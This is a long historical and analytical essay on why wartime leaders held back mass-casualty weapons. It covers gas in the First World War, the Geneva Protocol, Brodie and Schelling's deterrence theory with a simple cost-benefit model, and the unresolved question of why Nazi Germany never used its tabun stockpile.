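# Why wartime leaders have held back mass-casualty weapons, and whether rational restraint can be relied upon

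## What are mass-casualty weapons, and what does deterrence mean?

States at war have often held back weapons that could have killed very large numbers of people. The best-known case is Germany in 1945. By then German factories had made more than 12,000 tons of tabun, according to the review *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*. Tabun is a nerve agent, one of a family of highly lethal chemical weapons that German chemists discovered in the 1930s while looking for insecticides. Weekly (1988) recounts in *Proliferation of Chemical Warfare* that the Allies had nothing like it and learned it existed only when their troops overran the stocks in April 1945. When Adolf Hitler killed himself in besieged Berlin at the end of that month, he had lost the war and had little left to fear from retaliation, but Germany had not used the gas.

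The major powers, including Germany, together stored more than 400,000 tons of chemical agents during the Second World War. Japan used gas in China, but the general gas war that most people expected never came. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. One common explanation is that leaders weighed the consequences, above all retaliation, and decided that these weapons were not worth using. If that is right, it matters a good deal how far leaders can be relied on to reason this way in the next war.

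### The terms

A mass-casualty weapon can kill very many people in one use or in a short campaign. These weapons include chemical weapons (poisons such as chlorine, mustard gas and the nerve agents), biological weapons (germs and the toxins they produce) and nuclear weapons. Gas fits the definition a little less well, because on the battlefields of 1914–18 it injured far more people than it killed. It is included mostly because of what air forces might have done with it over cities. The German V-weapons, the V-1 flying bomb and the V-2 ballistic missile of 1944–45, carried ordinary explosive. They are a useful comparison because Germany fired them at cities while keeping its nerve agents in storage.

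Deterrence means dissuading an opponent from an act by making them expect to lose more than they gain from it. Deterrence by punishment is a threat to hurt the attacker in return, for example by warning that if they gas our cities, we will gas theirs. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to work, for example by giving every civilian a gas mask. Governments in the 1930s did both at once, which is one reason it is so hard to say which mattered.

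First use means being the first side in a war to use a given class of weapon. Retaliation in kind means responding with the same class of weapon, though a threat to respond in some other way can also deter. Credibility is the degree to which the opponent believes the threatener is able and willing to act. A country that can retaliate may still fail to deter an opponent who thinks it cannot.

A rational actor, in the sense that economists and strategists use, is a decision-maker who picks the option with the best expected result by their own goals and beliefs. The goals may be vile. Nazi Germany kept the nerve agent tabun off the battlefield during the same years that it murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, in gas chambers, and it could still count as rational under this definition. The beliefs may also be wrong. A general who attacks because of a false report about the enemy's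 factories can be reasoning correctly from bad information. Rational restraint means leaving a weapon unused because the expected harm to one's own goals outweighs the expected gains. It is not a sign of decency, and it ends if that judgment changes.

### Gas in the First World War

In the Hague Declaration of 1899, well before they used gas in war, the great powers agreed to give up projectiles whose object was to spread asphyxiating gases. Mattox (2020), in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, notes that every major power except the United States and Japan ratified it, but that it bound the signatories only in wars among themselves and lapsed as soon as a non-signatory joined in. The Hague conferences also produced a broader ban on poison and poisoned weapons, which all the major powers ratified.

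By the end of 1914 the war in the west had settled into trenches, and neither side could break through. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the German general staff, later wrote that the ordinary weapons of attack "often failed completely" against trenches. On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops released 150 tons of chlorine towards lines held by French and Algerian soldiers. The defenders broke, leaving a gap some four miles wide. An American colonel named Weekly, writing in an army journal, puts the French losses at 5,000 dead and 10,000 wounded. *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Schmaltz, Wolf and colleagues, 2017) gives at least 1,000 dead and 4,000 injured, and these lower figures are safer to use.

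Germany had modest aims for the gas attack at Ypres, according to its official history, which Humphries and Maker published in translation as *The First Use of Poison Gas at Ypres, 1915* (2007). The army had sought a weapon that could break through a dug-in enemy. By April, though, Falkenhayn had decided to shift his main effort to the Eastern Front, and he wanted the attack partly to test the new weapon and partly to hide the departure of his troops. He told the local command not to aim for too distant an objective. Many officers and men distrusted gas, and there were few reserves to exploit a success. When the first day went better than planned, the local command ordered an advance well beyond Ypres, and headquarters had to rein it in. The official history defends Germany's conduct in places, for example by insisting that releasing gas without a projectile broke no treaty, an argument Mattox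 calls hair-splitting.

The Germans' expectations about retaliation matter more for the theory of deterrence. According to the historian Jones, they believed the Allies could not respond because their capacity for chemical production was too small. But France and Britain were industrial powers, and both could in time make gas. Two senior commanders objected on moral and military grounds. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria also pointed out that the wind on that front blows mostly from the west, so a gas war would tend to favour the Allies. Falkenhayn went ahead, and five months later, on 25 September, the British released chlorine at Loos.

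The Allies were able to retaliate against Germany's gas attacks and did, but the threat of retaliation had not deterred Germany because it was not credible beforehand. Once the exchange had begun, fear of retaliation could no longer restrain either side, since each was already suffering it. Both kept looking for worse gases. Germany introduced phosgene at the end of 1915 and mustard gas in July 1917, and the Allies copied both. Mustard gas burned the skin as well as the lungs, so a mask alone was no longer enough. By Weekly's figures, the British army had about 20,000 gas casualties in the 27 months before mustard gas and over 160,000 in the 16 months after it.

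Gas casualties across all armies in the First World War are usually put at about 1.3 million, though some estimates are less than half of that. Mattox gives 1.29 million, of whom about 93 percent survived, which implies some 90,000 deaths. About 12 percent were left permanently disabled. Some officers used such numbers to argue that gas was humane because it put men out of action without killing most of them. Mattox replies that a count of deaths leaves out gratuitous suffering and the terror of survivors. He quotes a British sergeant major whose regiment, after being gassed, resolved to take no more prisoners.

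Soldiers and historians have never agreed on whether gas was useful. It won no decisive battle, and masks soon made the simpler gases less effective. Yet the armies fired more of it every year and planned to fire still more in 1919, which suggests they thought it worked. Gas also forced men to wear masks for hours, which exhausted them. On balance, it was much more useful for harassing an enemy than for defeating one.

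### The Geneva Protocol and the fear of gas from the air

After 1918, people worried more about attacks on cities than about trench warfare. Aircraft could now carry bombs far behind the front, and air-power theorists such as the Italian general Giulio Douhet and the American general Billy Mitchell wanted to load some of them with gas. In 1921 Lord Robert Cecil, a British statesman and a founder of the League of Nations (the forerunner of the United Nations), warned the League of the "wholesale destruction of the civil population" from the air. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026) recounts what followed. Cecil first proposed that scientists everywhere publish their research on war gases, reasoning that a weapon everybody understood would be impracticable to use. This was deterrence by denial, though nobody yet used the phrase. The plan failed, but a League committee consulted chemists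 and bacteriologists and concluded in 1924 that nobody had solved the problem of protecting civilians. It added that a country with a large chemical industry could prepare in secret and strike without warning.

The treaty that followed, the Geneva Protocol, came almost by accident out of a conference on the arms trade that the League convened in Geneva in May 1925. The American delegation proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them with no gas while their neighbours could go on making it. An export ban made sense only if nobody was allowed to use gas. The delegates therefore banned its use, taking the wording from a 1922 Washington treaty that had never come into force because France refused to ratify it. Poland insisted on adding germ warfare to the ban. The delegates signed the Protocol on 17 June 1925, and it took effect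 in 1928.

The Geneva Protocol forbids the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological methods in war, but not developing, making or storing them. It has no system of inspection and no penalties. The parties also "agree to be bound as between themselves", which, as Zanders explains, makes it a contract. A party is not bound towards an enemy that has not joined, and one side's violation releases the other. Many governments spelled this out in formal reservations. The list of parties in ProCon's *Geneva Protocol 1925* shows that the Soviet Union (1928) and Britain (1930) both reserved the right to disregard the Protocol against any enemy whose forces or allies broke it. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a guide from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the result as a no-first-use agreement. The United States, which had initiated the Protocol, did not ratify it until 1975, and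 Japan had still not ratified it when it went to war with China in 1937.

Few people in the 1930s trusted this document to protect them. Britain and France had already said at the Washington conference that states had broken earlier treaties without being punished, and that only a country's own readiness could ensure compliance. Italy's use of mustard gas in Ethiopia, which had no gas of its own, seemed to confirm this. Writers such as H. G. Wells and Bertrand Russell told the public to expect gas in the next war. By 1939 the British government had issued over 38 million gas masks to civilians, and Germany gave out over 28 million.

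### Three explanations of non-use

When the war came, the expected gas bombing did not happen. Three explanations for this kind of restraint recur in the literature, for nuclear and biological weapons as much as for gas.

Of the reasons for restraint, only fear of retaliation is deterrence in the strict sense. A leader holds back because the enemy would retaliate, on the battlefield or against the leader's own cities, and the damage would outweigh what the first strike gained.

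Leaders may hold back a weapon because it has little military value, even if nobody threatens to retaliate. Gas depends on the weather, endangers the troops who handle it, slows an advance, and does little to soldiers with good masks. Mattox suggests that the great powers may have decided that chemical weapons are "more trouble than they are worth", and may then have claimed moral credit for a decision they made for convenience.

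The remaining explanation is moral and legal norms. In the strong form, the norm is a taboo, a shared sense that using a weapon is wrong or unthinkable, apart from any calculation of the consequences. In a weaker form, a leader without scruples may still worry about the opinion of neutrals, allies or voters, and weigh their disapproval against the benefits of using the weapon.

Weekly ranks the restraints on gas, putting fear of retaliation first, military doubts second, and moral and legal objections last. His best evidence, as of 1988, was that nobody since the First World War had used gas against a country that could credibly reply with its own. This does less to separate the explanations than it seems to. A country that cannot reply in kind is usually poor, and its soldiers usually have no masks, so gas is also most effective against it. The norm against gas was also weakest for such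 places. In 1919 Winston Churchill, then the British minister for war, declared himself "strongly in favor of using poisoned gas against uncivilised tribes", though he had mainly non-lethal gases in mind, and the Protocol offered no protection to colonies. The use of gas in Ethiopia but not in France is therefore what we would expect under all three explanations.

The explanations for restraint are also hard to separate because they reinforce one another. Fear of gas led governments to hand out masks, which made gas less useful. Generals who disliked gas, or expected never to receive permission to use it, had little reason to train with it, and an untrained army gets little out of it. The law openly relied on the threat of reprisal. Whichever motive kept a weapon from being used, the outward result is the same, and a leader who felt all of them had no need to decide which was strongest. What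 leaders said afterwards is also poor evidence, since after a war they benefit from appearing to have had scruples.

This is why careful accounts hedge. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* lists several possible reasons for German restraint, including Hitler's own injury from mustard gas in the First World War, the lack of any need for gas while Germany was winning, and fear of retaliation once it was losing. Another review, *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*, says only that mutual stockpiles and fear of retaliation "possibly" explain the restraint. Stronger evidence can come from surviving records of what leaders and their staffs argued before they decided. It can also come from unusual cases in which the possible motives would have led to different decisions, such as when a weapon would have worked against an enemy who could not retaliate, or when retaliation no longer mattered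 to a leader.

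## Why would a calculating leader hold back?

Fear of retaliation, doubts about a weapon's usefulness and moral objections can all keep a leader from using it. Working out what a leader who weighed only gains and losses would do helps to tell these reasons apart. Strategists did most of this work with the atomic bomb in mind, but much of it also applies to gas.

Bernard Brodie, a Yale professor who wrote about naval strategy, read the news of Hiroshima on 7 August 1945. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he put sea power aside within days and began a book on nuclear strategy. He edited the book, *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), and wrote two of its chapters. He argued that the American military establishment had so far existed mainly to win wars, but that from then on "its chief purpose must be to avert them".

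Brodie thought the bomb favoured aggressors because it relied partly on surprise and terror. In passages reprinted by the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), he warned that the bomb would encourage aggression if a country could use it "without fear of substantial retaliation in kind". He therefore thought the most urgent step for American security was to make sure that the United States could still retaliate after an attack. Time magazine's 1946 review of the book picked out a conclusion that follows from the same reasoning, that an atomic arms race would be dreadful but a monopoly would be worse, because the one nation with bombs could use them with impunity. When the book was published, the United States had such a monopoly and had recently bombed Japan, which had no atomic weapons.

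Brodie made more limited claims about the bomb than some later strategists did. He expected it to deter direct attacks on great powers, but not to prevent the political crises that wars usually grow out of.

### A simple model

Brodie's reasoning fits into one line of algebra. A leader who cares only about results will use the weapon only if

G − N > qL

G is what the leader expects to gain from the weapon beyond what the same aircraft, guns and men could achieve with ordinary explosives. N is the harm the leader would suffer from using it even if the enemy never retaliated, such as gas blowing back over the leader's own troops, lost allies or disgrace. q is the leader's estimate of the chance of retaliation, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), and L is the loss that retaliation would cause.

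Suppose G is 30, N is 5 and L is 100, in arbitrary units of value to the leader. Without retaliation, using the weapon is worth 25. The expected loss from retaliation is 100 times q, which reaches 25 when q is 0.25. A leader will therefore use the weapon if they think the chance of retaliation is below one in four, and hold back if they think it is higher. The numbers are invented, and leaders need not calculate this explicitly, but the example makes it easy to see what happens when circumstances change.

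| Situation | G | N | L | The leader holds back if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 30 | 5 | 100 | 0.25 |
| Enemy troops have good gas masks | 15 | 5 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Important allies would object | 30 | 15 | 100 | 0.15 |
| The enemy can retaliate with nuclear weapons | 30 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.025 |
| Disgrace and blowback outweigh the gain | 30 | 35 | 100 | No threat needed |
| The leader has already lost nearly everything | 30 | 5 | 20 | Even certain retaliation is not enough |

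Deterrence by punishment works through q and L, and deterrence by denial works by lowering G. Law and public opinion raise N. A true taboo does not belong in the table, because a leader who finds a weapon unthinkable never weighs the costs and benefits of using it.

The last two rows matter most for telling the explanations apart. When N is larger than G, the leader holds back even against a defenceless enemy, so a threat of retaliation adds nothing. When L is small, even a fully credible threat fails. L counts only the extra loss that retaliation would bring, and a leader facing certain defeat may have little extra to lose. A calculating leader in that position could reasonably gamble on using the weapons, which is why Germany's failure to use its nerve gas in April 1945 needs explaining.

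The inequality also depends on the enemy holding back if the leader does. A chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960), by the American economist Thomas Schelling, examines what happens when neither side can count on this, a problem he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Suppose the leader in the base example puts the chance of retaliation at 0.4, which is well above the threshold for holding back. Now suppose the leader also sees a 0.2 chance that the enemy will strike first anyway, with the same loss of 100. Waiting now has an expected loss of 20. Attacking still brings a gain of 25 and an expected loss of 40 from retaliation, for a net loss of 15. Attacking has become the better choice, even though the threat of retaliation has not changed. The enemy can reason in the same way, so it has grounds to fear that the leader will strike first.

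### Every term is a belief

A leader acts on guesses about all of these quantities, including guesses about the weapon, the weather, the enemy's factories and the enemy's resolve.

In the model's terms, deterrence failed at Ypres in 1915 because the German command wrongly put q close to zero. In the base example, a leader who believes q is 0.1 expects to gain 15 from an attack. If q is actually 0.6, the same attack has an expected loss of 35. A leader can also make the opposite mistake by overestimating the enemy's stockpile, and will then hold back without good reason, deterred by a capability the enemy does not have.

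Leaders can misjudge N just as easily. The United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969), written for the Secretary-General by fourteen experts from as many countries, stressed that the effects of these weapons vary so much as to be partly unpredictable. Depending on conditions, an attack might be devastating or do almost nothing, and it might harm the side that launched it whether or not the victim retaliated. For germ weapons, the report cited natural epidemics, which persist and spread far beyond where they began. A cautious leader would treat this uncertainty as a reason in itself to hold back, but a leader inclined to take risks might not.

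The deterring side has to guess what the other leader expects. In *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a government study, American officials believed that Moscow would not start using chemical weapons in a conventional war against an opponent able to retaliate in kind. But in a general nuclear war, they thought it virtually certain that the Soviets would use gas if they saw an advantage in it. Both judgments fit the inequality. Once nuclear missiles are landing on a country's cities, retaliation with gas adds almost nothing to its losses, so L is close to zero. However, the study records what Americans expected of Soviet leaders, and that expectation was never tested.

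### Surviving the first strike

An attacker who can destroy the victim's weapons on the ground has little retaliation to fear. The chance of retaliation, q, is the chance that enough of the victim's forces survive multiplied by the chance that its leaders then decide to use them. If an attacker thinks these chances are 0.3 and 0.8, q is 0.24, just below the threshold in the base example, and the attack goes ahead. If the victim hides or protects its weapons and the chance of survival rises to 0.9, q rises to 0.72, well above the threshold.

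A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb an attack and still strike back with devastating effect. Brodie called for one in 1946, before the term existed. The nuclear powers later sought it mainly by spreading their weapons among bombers, underground silos and submarines. Submarines at sea are the hardest of these to find.

In the same book, Schelling argued that considering surprise attack can reverse the usual conclusions about disarmament. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to punish an attacker adequately, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying the one it is aimed at. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker can reduce it to 100 by firing 200. If it starts with 400, the attacker must fire two at each, or 800 in all, and if it starts with 800, the attacker must fire three at each, or 2,400. Two rivals with 200 missiles each are therefore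 close to being able to disarm one another, while two rivals with 800 each are far from it. A treaty that cut both sides from 800 to 200 would increase the temptation to strike first, even though it reduced the number of weapons.

Extra weapons add little once enough would survive an attack to ruin the enemy's economy. Brodie had already pointed out that if 2,000 bombs are enough to do that, it hardly matters that the enemy has 6,000.

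### Why a suicidal threat is hard to believe

Weapons that survive a first strike deter only if the attacker expects someone to fire them. Between nuclear powers there is good reason to doubt this, because retaliation cannot undo the attack and may provoke a second, worse one. A leader who is rational before the war should still be rational during it, so a threat to commit national suicide looks like a bluff.

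A nuclear threat is hardest to believe when it protects another country. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that nobody questioned whether American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether the United States would fire missiles for France. This mattered because the Soviet army in Europe was much stronger than NATO's conventional forces, and the United States relied on nuclear weapons to make up the difference. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* describe how an opponent can exploit this doubt through "salami tactics", taking so little at a time that no single step seems worth a nuclear war.

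One way to make a threat believable is to seem a little mad. Schelling took an illustration from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which an anarchist supplies bombs. The London police know this and leave him alone only because he carries explosive in his coat and they believe he would set it off. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried something similar on the American envoy Averell Harriman, warning him that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically".

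Schelling did not think it was sound policy for the United States to appear impetuous. He thought a government that has to look responsible in everything else could not keep up that appearance on its gravest decisions, and that a country spending $50 billion a year on defence ought to get something less dependent on a president's temper.

Schelling's own answer was for a government to give up some of its choices in advance. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, and an enemy who knows this has to plan for a fight. The Greek general Xenophon placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine for the same reason. A government that does this skillfully leaves the other side with the last chance to avoid conflict. Schelling saw the whole American alliance system as a way of removing options that the country might otherwise find too attractive in an emergency.

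A commitment of this kind makes safety depend on the other side's judgment. Schelling wrote that it would not be crazy to bind oneself to blow up the world, provided one could be sure that the Soviets understood the consequences and had control over themselves. That is a lot to be sure of, because if the other side's leader misreads the commitment or cannot control his own generals, he will trigger it, and the side that made it will have no way to stop.

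### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's best-known solution is for a leader to take steps that raise the risk of nuclear war breaking out through accident, panic, a misread signal or an officer acting on his own. The threat can then be credible even though no sane leader would choose such a war. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". American troops in Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet invasion, but an invasion that killed them would have started events that neither government could be sure of controlling.

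This is easier to believe than an outright threat, as the row of the table where L is 1,000 shows. A 3 percent risk has an expected loss of 30, which is more than the net gain of 25, so the opponent holds back. The side making the threat runs the same risk, which it might accept to protect something it values at more than 30, although it would never accept a certain loss of 1,000. Schelling criticised asking whether a trip wire works or does not work as "mistaking two simple extremes for a more complicated range of probabilities".

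Schelling also thought that governments run this risk whether they mean to or not. At the start of the Cuban missile crisis, on 22 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would answer any nuclear missile fired from Cuba with "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". The statement clashed with his own policy of keeping responses in proportion. Yet Schelling thought it was not wholly incredible, and that making it must have raised the chance that a single nuclear explosion would set off a full-scale war. That possibility would have remained even if Kennedy had promised moderation, because no government can guarantee how it will behave after a nuclear weapon has gone off on its territory.

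The method's obvious weakness is that the risk has to be real. If each of twenty crises carried a separate 3 percent chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would be about 54 percent. The method also depends on the opponent reading the danger correctly. In August 2026 Seibt, writing for the US Army War College's online journal, suggested that a threat of this sort might be what keeps China from attacking Taiwan, as doubts grow about America's ability and desire to defend the island. He called the strategy precarious because it depends on Chinese leaders' calculations and assumptions.

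Nuclear retaliation is so destructive that even a small, doubtful chance of it should deter a leader. Gas does less damage, so the threat of retaliation has to be fairly credible before it deters anyone. If this theory is right, restraint should fail more often with gas than with nuclear weapons, and should fail first where the victim obviously cannot retaliate.

### Is a ruined country worth having?

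A calculating leader might hold back to avoid retaliation, or because mass-casualty weapons may ruin what the leader hopes to win. A conqueror gains little from an irradiated city or from farmland that people cannot enter.

An older argument is that conquest is unprofitable however the armies fight. Norman Angell, a British journalist, claimed in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that it could no longer make an industrial nation richer. He argued that modern wealth consisted largely of credit, contracts and trade, which an army could destroy but not seize. If German soldiers looted the Bank of England, the panic would ruin German banks too. A government that annexed a province would have to pay to run it, while the inhabitants would still own the farms and factories. Angell did not say that war was impossible, though many readers thought he had.

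Four years later the great powers went to war anyway. Britain was Germany's largest export customer in 1913, and all the main belligerents traded heavily with one another. The war left most of them much poorer, so Angell was largely right that war would not be profitable. But governments in 1914 were more worried about their security, their allies and their standing than about trade, and many of their advisers expected a short war. Even an accurate argument about costs does not restrain leaders who care more about something else or who misjudge the costs.

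Trade explains even less about the choice of weapons. By the time a leader is considering gas, the war has usually ended trade with the enemy, so only trade with neutral countries is still at stake.

Liberman (1996) also gives evidence that Angell was wrong about the profits of conquest in some cases. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, he studied the German occupations of Belgium and northern France in the First World War and of most of Europe in the Second, the Allied occupation of Germany's industrial Ruhr district between the wars, the Japanese empire, and Soviet dealings with Eastern Europe. He found that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies if they repress opposition and force the population to collaborate.

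Occupied France is the clearest illustration. After the armistice of 1940, France had to pay Germany 400 million francs a day in "occupation costs", according to The Wilson Quarterly (2008), a sum so large that the Nazi authorities could not spend it all. Germany reduced the charge to 300 million in 1941 and later raised it to 500 million. Until 1943 Germany needed fewer than 40,000 officers, unfit or over age, to administer the country. The economic study *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* ranks these payments among the largest international transfers on record. In its model, they cost the French the equivalent of a 16 percent cut in consumption for twenty years.

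Alex Danchev, a professor of international relations who reviewed the book, did not accept so general a conclusion. He complained of Liberman's "disquieting self-assurance" and, in *Vassals can be good for you*, asked whether conquest was paying in Bosnia, Chechnya, Gaza or Sumatra. Those are fair questions about conquest in general, but they do little to weaken a claim about ruthless rule over industrial economies.

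Liberman's finding both weakens and strengthens the case for restraint. If conquest pays, leaders have one more reason to start wars. But the profits from France came from living workers and intact factories, so a conqueror who wanted those profits had good reason not to gas Lyon. The argument that mass-casualty weapons destroy what a conqueror hopes to gain therefore holds only where conquest is profitable, contrary to Angell's view.

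Fear of spoiling the prize protects only people whom the attacker wants to exploit. A government that is bombing cities to force a surrender may have no plans to occupy them, and one that wants land without its inhabitants has an incentive to kill them. German planners in 1941 expected tens of millions of people in the occupied Soviet Union to starve, and counted this as part of the plan. Gas and germs, in the words of the United Nations experts, "exercise their effects solely on living matter". Because they leave buildings and machines standing, fear of spoiling the prize is a weaker restraint on them than on the atomic bomb, except for agents that contaminate the ground for a long time.

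### Do the weapons cost too much?

The remaining economic argument is that mass-casualty weapons take money, materials and skilled people away from more useful weapons. For instance, a shortage of materials is one reason given for why Germany did not use its nerve agents.

However, a set of figures often cited in writing about terrorism seems to show that gas and germs are very cheap. Jewish Virtual Library's *Biological Terrorism* traces the figures to a 1987 book by Douglass and Livingstone, which quoted experts who appeared before a UN panel in 1969. The experts put the price of inflicting civilian casualties across one square kilometre at roughly $2,000 with ordinary explosives, $800 with a nuclear attack, $600 with nerve gas and $1 with germs. The numbers have changed in retelling, as an article from the Middle East Policy Council gives $800 as the price for nerve gas.

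These prices per square kilometre of casualties are a poor guide to the conclusions of the 1969 UN report. The report estimated that a substantial independent programme would take $5–10 billion over several years for nuclear weapons, and $1–5 billion each for chemical and biological weapons. Even so, it described chemical and biological weapons as "not a cheap substitute for other kinds of weapon". No country could rely on them alone, so it would still have to pay for a conventional army. The report also noted that a squadron of modern bombers costs far more than the bombs it carries. The prices per square kilometre leave out these costs. They also assume that the purpose is to kill civilians, whereas the experts thought a weapon should be judged by whether it achieved a particular military aim better than another would.

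U Thant, the UN Secretary-General, had said in 1968 that countries could make these weapons "quite cheaply, quickly and secretly", and he repeated it in his foreword to the UN volume. The experts partly agreed. They thought any developing country could acquire a limited capability, even though a full arsenal might be economically disastrous for it. High cost might therefore keep a poor country from building a large arsenal, but not a small one.

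The experts estimated that civil defence against gas and germs would cost a developed country of 100 to 200 million people more than $15–25 billion, and even that would not guarantee full protection. Attack was much cheaper, which helps to explain why governments came to depend more on the threat of punishment and less on denial.

Nuclear weapons also took fewer resources from other forces once the first factories existed. Brodie used an estimate of about $1 million per bomb, substantially less than the price of two Flying Fortress bombers, and calculated that what the United States had spent on the Second World War would have bought two or three hundred thousand of them. However, he expected bombs to stay scarce for fifteen or twenty years, so their owners would have to choose targets carefully. Such scarcity favours large cities as targets, because they are valuable and cannot move.

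The cost of a weapon mostly explains why a government does not build it. Once the arsenal is full, a leader has only the cost of delivery left to consider. Germany had already paid for its 12,000 tons of tabun, but in 1944 and 1945 it was short of aircraft and fuel, and a plane carrying gas could not carry anything else.

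## Why did Germany not use its nerve agents?

Tabun is a hard case for any theory of restraint, because Germany had thousands of tons of it while its enemies had none, its leaders had few scruples, and by 1945 they were losing the war. The case is also badly documented. Schmaltz (2017), in *Chemical Weapons Research on Soldiers and Concentration Camp Inmates in Nazi Germany*, found that the military offices and companies working on gas systematically destroyed their records from the autumn of 1944, and that officials gave orders orally to avoid leaving a written record. Historians therefore depend a good deal on later accounts by a few participants, and the two most informative of them were defendants at Nuremberg. Raymond Zilinskas, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, still called Hitler's restraint "a real mystery" in Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin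 gas remains unsolved* (2017).

Pity for the victims is the easiest motive to rule out. Concentration camp prisoners worked in the tabun factory at Dyhernfurth, near Breslau, with so little protection that the work ruined their health. In 1939 German doctors burned prisoners at the Sachsenhausen camp with mustard gas to test treatments, and experiments with chemical agents followed at two other camps. Germany was not winding the programme down either, since according to Schmaltz's figures the staff of the army's main gas testing ground peaked at 800 in 1944.

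### The conference of 15 May 1943

Otto Ambros was a chemist and a director of IG Farben, the company that had discovered the nerve agents tabun and sarin. From 1943 he also headed the government's committee on chemical weapons. After the war an American tribunal tried him with other IG Farben managers, and his evidence about gas appears in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*.

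Ambros testified that he was called to Berlin shortly before 15 May 1943 and then flew to Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. Representatives of the General Staff, several industrialists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, attended the meeting there. Gas was the last item on the agenda and took an hour. After Speer and one of his officials described the general situation, Ambros presented a table comparing the General Staff's requirements with Germany's production and stocks. For most types of gas, Germany had met less than half of the requirements.

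Hitler was disappointed and wanted to know why. Then he asked, "What is the other side doing?", and by Ambros's account he repeated the question for each of the main gases. When they reached mustard gas, Ambros said that some other countries could probably make more of it than Germany could. Hitler accepted this for countries with oil, but said that Germany had a special gas, tabun, and that "in this we have a monopoly". Ambros replied that he had good reason to think chemists abroad knew about tabun too, because descriptions of it went back to 1902 and sarin appeared in patents. In the part of the transcript reproduced by the French history site PHDN, he added that if Germany used these gases, other countries would very soon copy them and make much larger quantities.

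Ambros was wrong. No Allied government had developed a weapon from the old papers and patents. Florian Schmaltz, in an interview with the chemists' magazine Nachrichten aus der Chemie (2015), said that the Allies discovered the German nerve agents only in 1944 and were shocked. The American colonel Weekly dates the discovery to April 1945. By either account, Hitler had a monopoly on nerve agents in May 1943, when Ambros told him that he probably did not.

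A mistake like this can change a decision even if nobody makes a new threat. In the simple model of a leader's choice, using the weapon was worth 25 before any retaliation. Suppose the leader puts the chance of retaliation at 0.4 and thinks that an enemy with only the older gases could inflict a loss of 60. The expected loss is then 24, which is less than 25, so a calculating leader attacks. If an adviser persuades him that the enemy also has nerve agents, his estimate of the loss might rise to 100 and the expected loss to 40, so he holds back. In this invented example, the leader's decision changes although the enemy's real arsenal stays the same.

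His forecast that others would soon catch up is harder to judge, because nobody tested it. In the First World War, the French took about eleven months to fire mustard gas of their own after Germany introduced it, and the British took longer still. A similar delay after May 1943 would have left Germany the only country with nerve agents until around the Normandy landings. But the Allies did not need nerve agents to retaliate, since they had plenty of mustard gas and phosgene and the aircraft to drop them.

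Secondary accounts tend to oversimplify this episode. The National Interest's *Chemical Weapons* attributes German restraint to deterrence, and adds that the Germans did not know how far their nerve agents surpassed Allied gases. An ABC-CLIO reference work says Hitler's advisers were certain that Britain and the United States had similar weapons. If Ambros told the truth, Hitler suspected that he had an advantage and an adviser gave him reasons to doubt it. In a HistoryNet post, a history professor describes a student's argument that is much the same as Ambros's. The student, an American officer once trained in chemical warfare, reasoned that any literate society could make gas by the 1940s, so introducing it would have brought Germany no lasting advantage. The professor found this plausible, but wrote that after 25 years of teaching he still had no really satisfactory answer.

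Ambros said people around Hitler wanted to use gas, but he did not think Hitler himself did. The army high command proposed expanding tabun production at the same conference, but withdrew the plan a few months later. In August 1944, about two months after the Allies landed in Normandy, Speer called Ambros in because the advocates of gas were pressing again for its use. Ambros said he gave the same advice as before, and Speer agreed with him. He named the advocates as Robert Ley, the head of the Nazi labour organisation, Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, and Martin Bormann, Hitler's secretary.

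### Speer's account, and how far to believe either man

Speer had given his own version two years earlier, at the main trial of the Nazi leaders. In June 1946 the American prosecutor Robert Jackson asked him whether anyone had proposed gas warfare late in the war. According to Famous Trials' *Cross-Examination of Albert Speer*, he answered that he had not observed this directly, but that in the autumn of 1944 associates of Ley and Goebbels had told him the two men were discussing using tabun and sarin.

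Speer said that about three factories were making these gases at full speed until November 1944, and that Allied bombing had not damaged any of them. In October he asked Hitler to let him stop production, arguing that air raids had made the ingredients scarce and that other industries needed them. Hitler replied that production had to continue whatever happened. Speer said he cut off the ingredients anyway, and that production slowed around the end of the year and then stopped.

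Speer insisted that nobody in the armed forces wanted a gas war. "All sensible Army people" considered it "utterly insane", because the Allies controlled the air and would soon have brought catastrophe on unprotected German cities. When Jackson suggested that Speer had held back for the same reason, Speer added that the war was lost by then and that he did not want anyone to commit international crimes that the victors could hold against the German people.

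The two accounts agree closely, but they may not be independent. Speer's testimony was public long before Ambros gave his. Even a small New Zealand newspaper carried a summary, Grey River Argus' *War Crime Trials* (1946), which named Goebbels and Ley as the men who had urged the use of the gases. Ambros admitted he had never spoken to any of the three advocates he named, so he may have taken the list from Speer or from Nuremberg gossip. None of the three could contradict either witness, because Ley and Goebbels had killed themselves in 1945 and Bormann had disappeared.

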